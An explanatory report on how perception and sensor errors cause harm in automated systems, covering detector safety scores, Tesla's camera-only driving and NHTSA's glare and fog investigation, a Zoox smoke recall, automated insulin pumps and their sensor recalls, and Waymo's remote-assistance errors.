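In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision, the share of detections that are correct, was 100 percent. But its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's path.

The new safety score can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. On KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). In a simulated motorway scene, a third detector, RRC, found only 4 percent of the objects while YOLOv3 found 23 percent, but RRC had the higher safety score (0.19 against 0.14) because it found more of the objects that mattered. All three are older networks, so the comparison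 is more useful for judging the score than for judging current detectors.

The scale needs careful interpretation because the researchers chose the harm factors and category names themselves. They call scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and associate them with a low probability of minor injuries. YOLOv3 falls into this category on KITTI even though it missed 40 percent of the objects.

The measure would have caught only part of the problem in Tempe. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg throughout, so the heavy penalty for missing a person would probably not have applied. The tracking part would have lowered the score if each new label had counted as a new object. But the fatal error was in her predicted path, and Volk and colleagues state that their measure does not cover prediction or planning. A developer would also need a test that compares predicted paths with the ones people took and gives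 more weight to errors that bring the car closer to a collision.

### Correcting perception while the car is driving

A safety score helps developers choose a system before it goes on the road. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) describe a way to compensate for perception errors as they occur. They tested it on a simulated car that uses cameras to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead.

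The researchers drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and camera-based estimates. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, which takes a camera-based estimate and returns a set of states the car might really be in, where an ordinary network would return only one. The software then controls the car as if it were in the riskiest of these states, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane. If the camera-based estimate of the gap to the car ahead is 30 m but the set runs from 22 to 34 m, the simulated car brakes as if the gap were 22 m.

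For this to guarantee safety, the set must always contain the true state, and the controller must be safe when it has perfect information. There must also be a measure of risk under which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect information, but with camera perception alone it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, which had fog and rain, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 percent) safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of only 2.8 percent.

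In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the computed set. On data not used to train the network, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, which is far too low for a car on a public road. The steering controller also seems to matter. One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures, while another was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather runs on the same roads. A controller that keeps the car further from its limits may be more likely to stay safe when the set is occasionally wrong.

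The experiments involved no pedestrians, but the principle fits both crashes. Uber's software could have planned for the most dangerous of several plausible paths rather than the one that matched the latest label, and Cruise's could have acted as if the missing woman was under the car until evidence showed otherwise. Either approach would have worked only if the possibilities considered had included what was actually happening. Uber's 2018 design did not include crossing mid-block as a possible goal, so a set of paths based on its available goals would have left out Herzberg's.

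## Tesla: driving by camera in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver assistance system relies on cameras alone, whereas Uber's and Cruise's cars also carried lidar and radar. When low sun, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, the software has to detect this and alert the driver in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which it suspects the software detected the problem too late or not at all.

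Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In fog, the driver can't see how much of the road the cameras still detect.

### Noticing that a sensor has become unreliable

A working camera still passes its diagnostics in fog. If the fog hides a stopped lorry, the object detector finds nothing, just as it would on an empty road. Under ISO 21448, the fog is a triggering condition. It can also impair all the forward-facing cameras at once, which is a common-cause failure.

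Residuals catch only some of these cases. If the software is tracking a car ahead and the car vanishes from the image, the failed prediction is a useful warning. But if fog hid the car from the start, the software predicts an empty road and detects an empty road, so there is no residual. A running reliability score based on residuals, like the one in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, would stay high even though the camera could not see the car.

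The software therefore has to detect the obstruction. It can count the pixels stuck at maximum brightness, measure how much contrast remains in the distance, or check how far ahead the lane markings are visible. It can also record how far away other vehicles are when it first detects them. If oncoming cars usually appear at 150 m and now appear at 50 m, fog is probably blocking the camera's view. Engineers can also train a neural network on images labelled as fog, glare or dust. Each method needs a threshold, and if engineers make it too sensitive, the car warns about harmless sunlight until drivers ignore the warnings.

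The car also has to slow down or warn the driver when visibility drops, before any obstacle appears. Suppose it enters fog at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and its cameras can detect a stationary vehicle only within 60 m. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 64 m, so the car would hit the vehicle even if it braked immediately. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, stopping takes 124 m. With that delay, the car could stop within 60 m only if it were travelling at about 65 km/h or less.

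In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between a condition that reduces visibility coming into view and the system recognising it, between first detection and the alert, and between the alert and the system switching off. The request excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain (wipers) and darkness (headlights).

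### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Until 2021, Tesla's cars combined a forward radar with their cameras. Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021) quotes the company's notice that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar. The next major version of FSD stopped using radar data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to talk chief executive Elon Musk out of the change, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

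As Tesla began the switch away from radar, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough, and sent it to new and existing cars as an update. Radar had provided a second measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Without it, the car depended on this software to detect when its cameras were failing.

### The nine crashes

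NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another crash caused an injury. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, with no further deaths or injuries.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA writes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that it still does not know when Tesla released the update or which cars have it.

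NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A residual could have warned the software only in the crashes where it lost track of the vehicle.

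Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla does not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it would have had any effect on the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Using the sensor's raw light measurements can help if image processing would otherwise discard detail in very bright areas, but a saturated pixel's raw measurement contains no such detail. Fog and dust pose a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether direct photon counting would have improved detection.

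The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which the system was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

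Nine may therefore be an undercount. It also can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. People also crash in fog, and although these crashes show how the system can fail, they are not enough to determine whether it fails more often than a human driver.

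### The investigation and "Radar Saves Us"

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that this stage usually takes up to 18 months, in this case until September 2027, after which the agency either closes the case or seeks a recall.

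On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, including one about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It asked for related internal messages, test records and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

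Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss. The title and NHTSA's interest make this plausible, but the document is not public. It could describe a broad safety advantage for radar or only a few incidents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including this one. No answer about the document appears to have become public since then, and perhaps none will. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that in August 2025 Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response in the same investigation, so there was no public version.

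Other NHTSA requests concern the driver's role. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is watching the road can easily miss a silent message on a screen. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many unnecessary alerts, and NHTSA has asked for the studies behind it.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they match what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post whose video said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over as visibility gets worse.

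### Whether a second kind of sensor helps

Tesla's main argument against radar is that it creates conflicts the software can't resolve. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk asked in a tweet quoted by InsideEVs. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave manhole covers and overpasses as examples of such conflicts in a 2021 talk. Automotive radar of that time measured height poorly, so an echo from a bridge above the road could look like one from a stopped lorry beneath it. Musk repeated the argument in August 2025, according to Teslarati, writing that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention".

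Musk had conceded in private messages to Electrek's editor, however, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision." He said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. The editor replied that high-resolution radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. His objection in these messages was therefore to the quality of the available radar, and it weakens as radar improves.

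Supporters of using several sensor types argue that the sensors fail in different conditions. A typical automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so most of the signal passes through. Visible light and the near-infrared light of a lidar have much shorter wavelengths and scatter strongly. Sun glare doesn't affect radar. Srikanth Thirumalai, an engineering executive at the robotaxi company Waymo, called lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Waymo and Tesla each have a commercial interest in defending the design they chose.

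Musk's question about which sensor to believe can be answered with probabilities. Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 has a stopped vehicle in the lane. The radar detects 95 percent of these vehicles but also reports a false obstacle on one clear stretch in 1,000. The camera almost never reports a false obstacle, but how many real ones it misses depends on visibility. The table shows what the car should conclude when the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not. The figures are illustrative and assume the two sensors err independently.

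| Visibility | Real obstacles the camera misses | Chance that the radar's obstacle is real |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Light haze | 5% | 1 in 210 |
| Strong glare | 50% | 1 in 22 |

With the 1 percent braking threshold from the earlier example, the car should rely on the camera in clear air and light haze, and on the radar in strong glare. Always relying on this radar would make the car brake for about ten false obstacles for every real one, which is the problem Tesla describes. If the car instead always relied on the camera, it would gain nothing from the radar in glare.

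A camera-only car has no conflict to resolve, but it has less information. In the same strong glare, when the camera detects nothing, the chance of a hidden obstacle on any given stretch of road is about 1 in 20,000. That is far too low to justify hard braking, so the car can only reduce its overall speed or alert the driver.

Choosing correctly between the camera and the radar depends on knowing how many obstacles the camera is missing. If the software assumes normal visibility while the camera faces the sun, it will dismiss a correct radar warning. A car with radar therefore also needs to detect when its camera is degraded, but it can do this by comparing the camera's detections with the radar's over time. Radar recognises moving vehicles fairly reliably because their speed changes the frequency of the echo. If the radar has tracked ten moving vehicles in the camera's view over the last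 minute and the camera has detected only five, the camera is probably missing about half of them. Ten vehicles give only a rough estimate, though, and the method doesn't work on an empty road.

### Unexpected braking after the switch to cameras

If radar had been the main cause of false obstacles, removing it should have reduced unnecessary braking. NHTSA investigated such braking in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 and announced this on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

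In a typical complaint, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds although nothing was in its lane. A drop of 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the maximum that Uber allowed its test cars. Many drivers described sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

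NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) states that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Complaints to the agency rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. Cameras evidently produce false alarms too, so removing radar did not solve the problem of unexpected braking and may have made it worse for a time. The complaints also coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the timing does not prove that removing radar caused them.

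The later figures are more favourable to Tesla. It released two software updates in early 2022 aimed at unexpected braking, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some owners may have stopped reporting the problem, but the decline is large and happened without Tesla restoring radar.

However, if engineers reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, the system may miss more real hazards. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how those changes affected the number of real hazards missed. Tesla's complete answer was among those postponed to September. Without these figures, the fall in complaints cannot show that the cameras perceive the road better.

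The agency identified no collisions among the nearly 26,000 cars with reports of unexpected braking, and it closed the case because of the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Stopping completely on a freeway is more dangerous than the braking in the complaints NHTSA studied, in which the cars kept moving. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways before the impacts, reportedly while using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver assistance system.

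A fair test of radar would compare the same cars on the same roads with and without it. Tesla has used both designs, and NHTSA has asked the company for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change. The agency has also asked how far away the current sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

### Smoke and a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor

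Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, equips its vehicles with cameras, lidar and radar. On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi without passengers came to a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where emergency crews had not put out cones. It drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

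In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says the defective software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. The recall covered all 105 vehicles with the software. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind. It took extra measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires, then released updated software on 15 July, the day before it filed the report.

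The vehicle entered the scene despite having several types of sensor. Radar can detect a fire engine through smoke, but it does not show that firefighters are at work or that the lane is unsafe. Lidar can detect the smoke itself, but the software has to interpret it. If the software treats every cloud as solid, the car will brake for exhaust fumes and steam, but filtering out such clouds may also remove a useful warning of a fire.

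Zoox left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the sensors missed something or the software misjudged what they had detected. The incident would be evidence against the claim that different sensor types compensate for one another's weaknesses if the sensors were at fault, but it would be little evidence about the choice of sensors if the software misjudged good data. In either case, the vehicle needed a rule for slowing down before it entered smoke it could not see through.

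## Automated insulin delivery: glucose sensors and what the user enters

When fog blocks a car's cameras, the car can usually reduce the danger by slowing down. An insulin pump has no equally safe response to a doubtful reading, because too much insulin and too little can both kill.

Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose, a sugar, out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they have to take it. They usually try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Below 70 they have hypoglycaemia, which in severe cases causes seizures, unconsciousness or death. High glucose does most of its damage over years, but someone who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours.

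### How the loop works

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every one to five minutes and sends the reading to an algorithm on the pump or a phone. The algorithm predicts future glucose levels and sets the insulin dose. The pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow, the basal rate, and adds larger single doses, called boluses.

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood, so its readings lag behind blood glucose. The review *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* says users must account for this delay when glucose is changing rapidly. If the delay is ten minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high, and a person at 65 mg/dL sees 85. When glucose rises after a meal, the reading is too low.

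Insulin delivered under the skin also typically takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, while sugar from a meal can reach the blood within minutes. An algorithm that waits for the sensor to register a meal therefore doses late. In most systems, called hybrids, the user enters each meal's carbohydrate content and the pump gives a bolus in advance. The algorithm assumes this entry is correct, much as a robotaxi may rely on an answer from remote staff, and no sensor can confirm it at the time.

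### What the accuracy figures leave out

Researchers usually express a sensor's accuracy as its mean absolute relative difference (MARD). *The Role of Remote Glucose Management Using Real-time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* explains that this is the average size of the gap between the sensor's readings and those of a reference method, as a percentage. A sensor that reads 110 and then 90 when the reference is 100 both times has a MARD of 10 percent.

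Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 had a MARD of 7.8 percent in a study that compared it with a laboratory analyser in 108 people, according to *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes*. In *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report a MARD of 9.1 percent for a newer sensor, the Yuwell CT3, in 71 adults over 14 days.

A sensor's mean absolute relative difference (MARD) depends on the patients and the reference test. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, which covers diabetes emergencies and uses bedside blood tests as the reference, the Libre 3 had a MARD of 10.6 percent. For the Libre 2 and 3 together, it was 13.6 percent on the first day of wear and 13.9 percent when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where an error matters most. The 13.9 percent figure is fairly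 uncertain because only 65 of the study's 1,498 comparisons were in that range.

MARD ignores the direction of an error. A sensor that always reads 10 percent low has the same MARD as one that reads 10 percent high half the time and 10 percent low the other half, though only the first is biased. Because MARD is an average, it also gives little information about rare large errors. *Measurement Performance of Two Continuous Tissue Glucose Monitoring Systems* compared two older sensors with fingerstick blood tests in 20 adults. When participants had to decide on treatment, about 14 percent of readings were off by more than 20 mg/dL or 20 percent, and just under 1 percent by more than 50. Between 2 and 4 readings in 1,000 were too high by that larger amount, an error that leads to an insulin overdose.

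### One wrong reading and the dose that follows

Suppose a person's target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL (their sensitivity). If the sensor reads 200, the correction dose is (200 − 110) / 50 = 1.8 units. But if the true value is 130, the right dose is only 0.4 units, and 1.8 units will lower glucose by 90 mg/dL, to about 40, which is dangerously low. The reading in this example is 54 percent too high, and errors that large are rare.

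Pump software has several limits that reduce the harm. It reduces each new dose by the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses, called insulin on board. It also limits the rate of delivery and suspends the basal rate when glucose is low or on course to become low. The table applies these limits to the example. The figures are illustrative and assume that the person doesn't eat or exercise and that a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour would otherwise hold glucose steady.

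| What the software does | Extra insulin | Where true glucose ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the full correction, then repeats it five minutes later | 3.6 units | Far below 40 mg/dL |
| Subtracts active insulin, so gives the correction only once | 1.8 units | 40 mg/dL |
| Also delivers at most 0.1 units every five minutes; the error lasts 30 minutes | 0.6 units | 100 mg/dL |
| Same limits, but the error lasts 90 minutes | 1.8 units | 40 mg/dL |
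| Same again, then suspends the basal rate for an hour once the sensor recovers | 1.8 units, less 0.8 withheld | 80 mg/dL |

Subtracting active insulin prevents the kind of accumulation that brought down the Lion Air 737 MAX, where each MCAS command added to the ones before. The rate limit gives the sensor time to recover or the user time to notice. Suspension acts more slowly than readers might infer from the last row, because insulin already under the skin keeps working, and the person might still need sugar in the meantime.

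None of these limits corrects a lasting error, because the dose and the safeguard depend on the same sensor. If the sensor stays 70 mg/dL too high, it will read 110 when true glucose has dropped to 40. The algorithm predicted 110, so the residual is zero and the software does not suspend insulin delivery.

### Pressure on the sensor

Sleeping on a glucose sensor squeezes the small blood vessels around it, which lowers the reading even though blood glucose has not dropped. *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* summarises a 2013 study in which sensors gave readings more than 25 mg/dL away from the median when people lay on them.

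These false lows can trigger the function that is supposed to prevent real ones. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes the usual rule in one pump, the MiniMed 640G. The pump suspends basal insulin when the reading is less than 70 mg/dL above a limit set by the user and the software predicts that it will come within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. With the limit at 60, the reading has to be below 130 and predicted to fall to 80. If a sleeper with a steady glucose of 120 rolls onto the sensor, the reading can easily meet both conditions. If the user does nothing, delivery resumes after two hours at most. With the numbers from the example above, two hours without basal insulin would leave the user 1.6 units short and raise glucose to about 200.

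Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a 10-year-old boy with an automated pump for 14 days. Pressure on his sensor repeatedly caused false low readings, the pump reduced or suspended his insulin, and his glucose then rebounded. His carers intervened on 12 of the 14 nights and gave 18 manual corrections. After each correction they had to watch him for 90 to 120 minutes, because the pump had also resumed delivery and the combined insulin could cause a real low. Frequent alarms also made the carers less responsive to them. Altnickel selected this case and had no comparable record from before the boy used the system, so it illustrates the sequence but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

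A pressure low typically starts with a sharp drop in readings and ends with a quick rebound, a pattern that software can look for. In a simulation, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained a dosing algorithm to favour more insulin when readings changed by more than 15 mg/dL between measurements. This raised the average dose after a simulated pressure low from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute, which reduced the wrongful cut in insulin but did not remove it. However, a real crash in glucose can also begin with a sharp drop, and giving more insulin then would make it worse. The rebound would distinguish a pressure low from a real crash, but it comes only after the algorithm has had to set the dose.

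### Abbott's faulty sensors

Pressure affects one sensor for a few hours at most, but a manufacturing fault can affect many sensors for as long as people wear them. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the United States, and estimated that about half of these had already been used or had expired. By then it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries.

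The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" by 7 January 2026. The notice doesn't give the number caused by the sensor, and calculating a rate would require a worldwide count of faulty sensors.

The notice warns that false readings may lead to wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin. It mentions connected pumps when it explains where to find a sensor's serial number, but its counts do not separate pump users from other patients, so it does not establish whether an automated pump injured anyone. Libre 3 sensors supply readings to automated systems, including the one used by the boy in Altnickel's report. If such a sensor read 60 mg/dL too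 low, a pump would give no correction at a true glucose of 170 mg/dL, and at 125 it might suspend insulin. The software would be making the same mistake as a person who skips a dose, but it can repeat that mistake every few minutes through the night.

The algorithm needs a second source to expose a steady bias like this, which in practice is a blood glucose test. Abbott tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. Its announcement says internal testing identified the fault, while Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, a page for customers, says the company learned of it from users who reported wrong readings. Both accounts may be true, but the second means that patients were part of the detection system.

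An earlier, much smaller recall involved the opposite error. It covered a small number of Libre 3 sensors from three US lots (Abbott, 2024), which could read falsely high, according to Medical Device Network. An automated pump would respond to such a sensor by delivering an overdose of insulin, as in the worked example.

### When the pump's own checks go wrong

Software can also misinterpret accurate sensor readings. Tandem, an American pump maker, found a defect in version 7.9 of its software when used with its dosing algorithm, Control-IQ+. If the sensor connection dropped out and the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, the software calculated the wrong glucose trend, and the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 85 units. Tandem phoned the affected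 customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, so that their pumps would deliver insulin at the rates programmed for each person. For many sensor problems, this is a better fallback than stopping delivery because it still supplies basal insulin without needing a glucose reading.

Tandem's Mobi pump suspends insulin delivery when it detects blocked tubing, but some pumps detect blockages that aren't there. The suspension then causes the lack of insulin that the alarm is meant to warn about, and it lasts until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts the pump. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had linked 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths to this problem by 28 October 2026. A separate FDA notice concerns Mobi software that can wrongly detect a failed motor.

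A false alarm from an automated insulin pump can't be treated as a harmless error, because a sleeping user may not respond for hours. Cruise's robotaxi had a similar weakness because its designers treated pulling over as a safe response regardless of what had triggered it.

### Meals the user forgets or gets wrong

A wrong meal entry can do more damage than most sensor errors. Suppose someone needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, enters 60 g and eats only half the meal. The pump gives six units instead of the three needed. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the three extra units can lower it by 150 mg/dL. The software can stop basal delivery when the readings start to fall, but it can't remove the bolus already delivered.

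If the user forgets to announce a meal, glucose rises. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) points out that a malfunctioning controller or pump can produce the same situation. The algorithm has to identify the cause because a forgotten meal requires more insulin, while a leaking tube has to be replaced.

Trials suggest that current systems protect people from low glucose after a meal eaten without a bolus but control the high poorly. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 18 adults with type 1 diabetes each spent two eight-hour sessions in a clinic and ate a standard meal without a bolus. An automated system controlled insulin delivery, using a faster insulin in one session and a standard one in the other. Among the 17 people analysed, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 49.3 percent of the session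 with the faster insulin and 39.9 percent with the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Participants spent little time in hypoglycaemia with either insulin.

*Fully closed-loop systems* describes a more encouraging trial at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents used a modified open-source system for three periods of three days, entering carbohydrate amounts in one, announcing meals without amounts in another and announcing nothing in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in all three. Glucose below 54 mg/dL was slightly more common when they entered amounts (1.05 percent of the time) than in the other two periods (0.0 percent). The camp results aren't directly comparable with the clinic results, because they cover whole days and nights while the clinic sessions centred on a single meal. A trial of sixteen people at a camp is also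 too small to show that announcements are unnecessary.

### Checking the sensor against blood

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested controllers on 212 simulated three-day tasks with unreported meals, sensor errors, leaking pumps and illness. It compared OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm, with large language models that made a decision every hour and could request a fingerstick test. On a 100-point score that combines time in a narrow glucose range, time with low glucose and glucose variability, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.5 and OpenAPS 71.2. The other four models scored between 66.3 and 70.6.

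The averages are close, but two tasks show what the extra measurement can and can't do. In one, a simulated nine-year-old missed breakfast after a meal bolus and then exercised while her sensor read too high. Claude requested a blood test, which gave 50 mg/dL when the sensor showed about 94, and gave her sugar. The next day it tested again at about the same time and found another low that the sensor had missed. Over the three days she spent about 2.5 hours below 70 mg/dL, compared with nearly eight under OpenAPS. A real child would have to be awake and willing to do the test.

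In the other task, a pump's tubing leaked and the sensor sometimes read too high. Meter readings exposed the sensor error and Claude noticed the disagreement, but it mostly misattributed the weak effect of insulin to unreported food or changing needs. It replaced the tubing set once, which worked, but when the leak returned it kept adding insulin instead. It gave 59 boluses in three days. The simulated girl's glucose was in the narrow range 11 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent under OpenAPS. Li and colleagues conclude that such a controller needs dose limits, an estimate of active insulin and monitoring for low glucose.

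The user's reports also affected the score. In a leak scenario with hourly decisions, reporting meal times and amounts raised the score from 55 to 60, and adding written descriptions of events raised it to 98. Without any reports, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only about 10 points. Each figure comes from a single simulated run, but the large gap suggests that a few words from the user can help more than frequent readings.

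Measuring ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, could provide another check. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable sensor that continuously measures both glucose and ketones. If ketones rise while the glucose reading is normal, the glucose sensor may be reading too low. Ketone readings would not reveal an insulin overdose, and a fault in the shared patch might affect both measurements.

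### Weighing the faults against the benefits

Automated insulin delivery has substantial measured benefits. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, found that it reduced time above 180 mg/dL by about two hours a day and time below 70 mg/dL by about 20 minutes. In type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found about five more hours a day in the normal range. Fully automated systems, which don't need users to announce meals, can help too. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis. They were in range 52.8 percent of the time with a fully automated system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment, and the automated system also slightly reduced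 their time with low glucose.

Trials outside a clinic include much of the trouble that arises in everyday use, since participants sleep on their sensors and forget to enter meals like anyone else. They are less likely to reveal rare faults. If a defect seriously injured one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among the 436 people who received automated delivery in the type 2 trials would be only about 4 percent. Regulators have to find such defects through reports after sale, as happened with the Libre and Mobi recalls.

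Even so, the trial results favour automation for most users. Switching it off would prevent wrong automatic doses, but users would still have to base their doses on sensor or meter readings, and the FDA warns that falsely low readings may lead people to make wrong treatment decisions too.

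## Waymo: closed roads, school buses and answers from remote staff

Like an insulin pump that calculates a meal dose from a carbohydrate figure its sensors can't confirm, a robotaxi depends on outside information: a stored map, updates that the company sends to the whole fleet, and answers from staff in another city. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In 2025 and 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes and past school buses that had stopped for children. At least once, a car that had stopped correctly for a bus drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

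### Live sensing, the map and outside help

A robotaxi's map stores lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and other things that seldom change. The car compares the map with its lidar and camera data to work out which lane it is in, and uses the map alone for anything beyond the sensors' range. If a road crew closes a lane, the map is wrong until someone updates it, and the car has to detect the closure itself.

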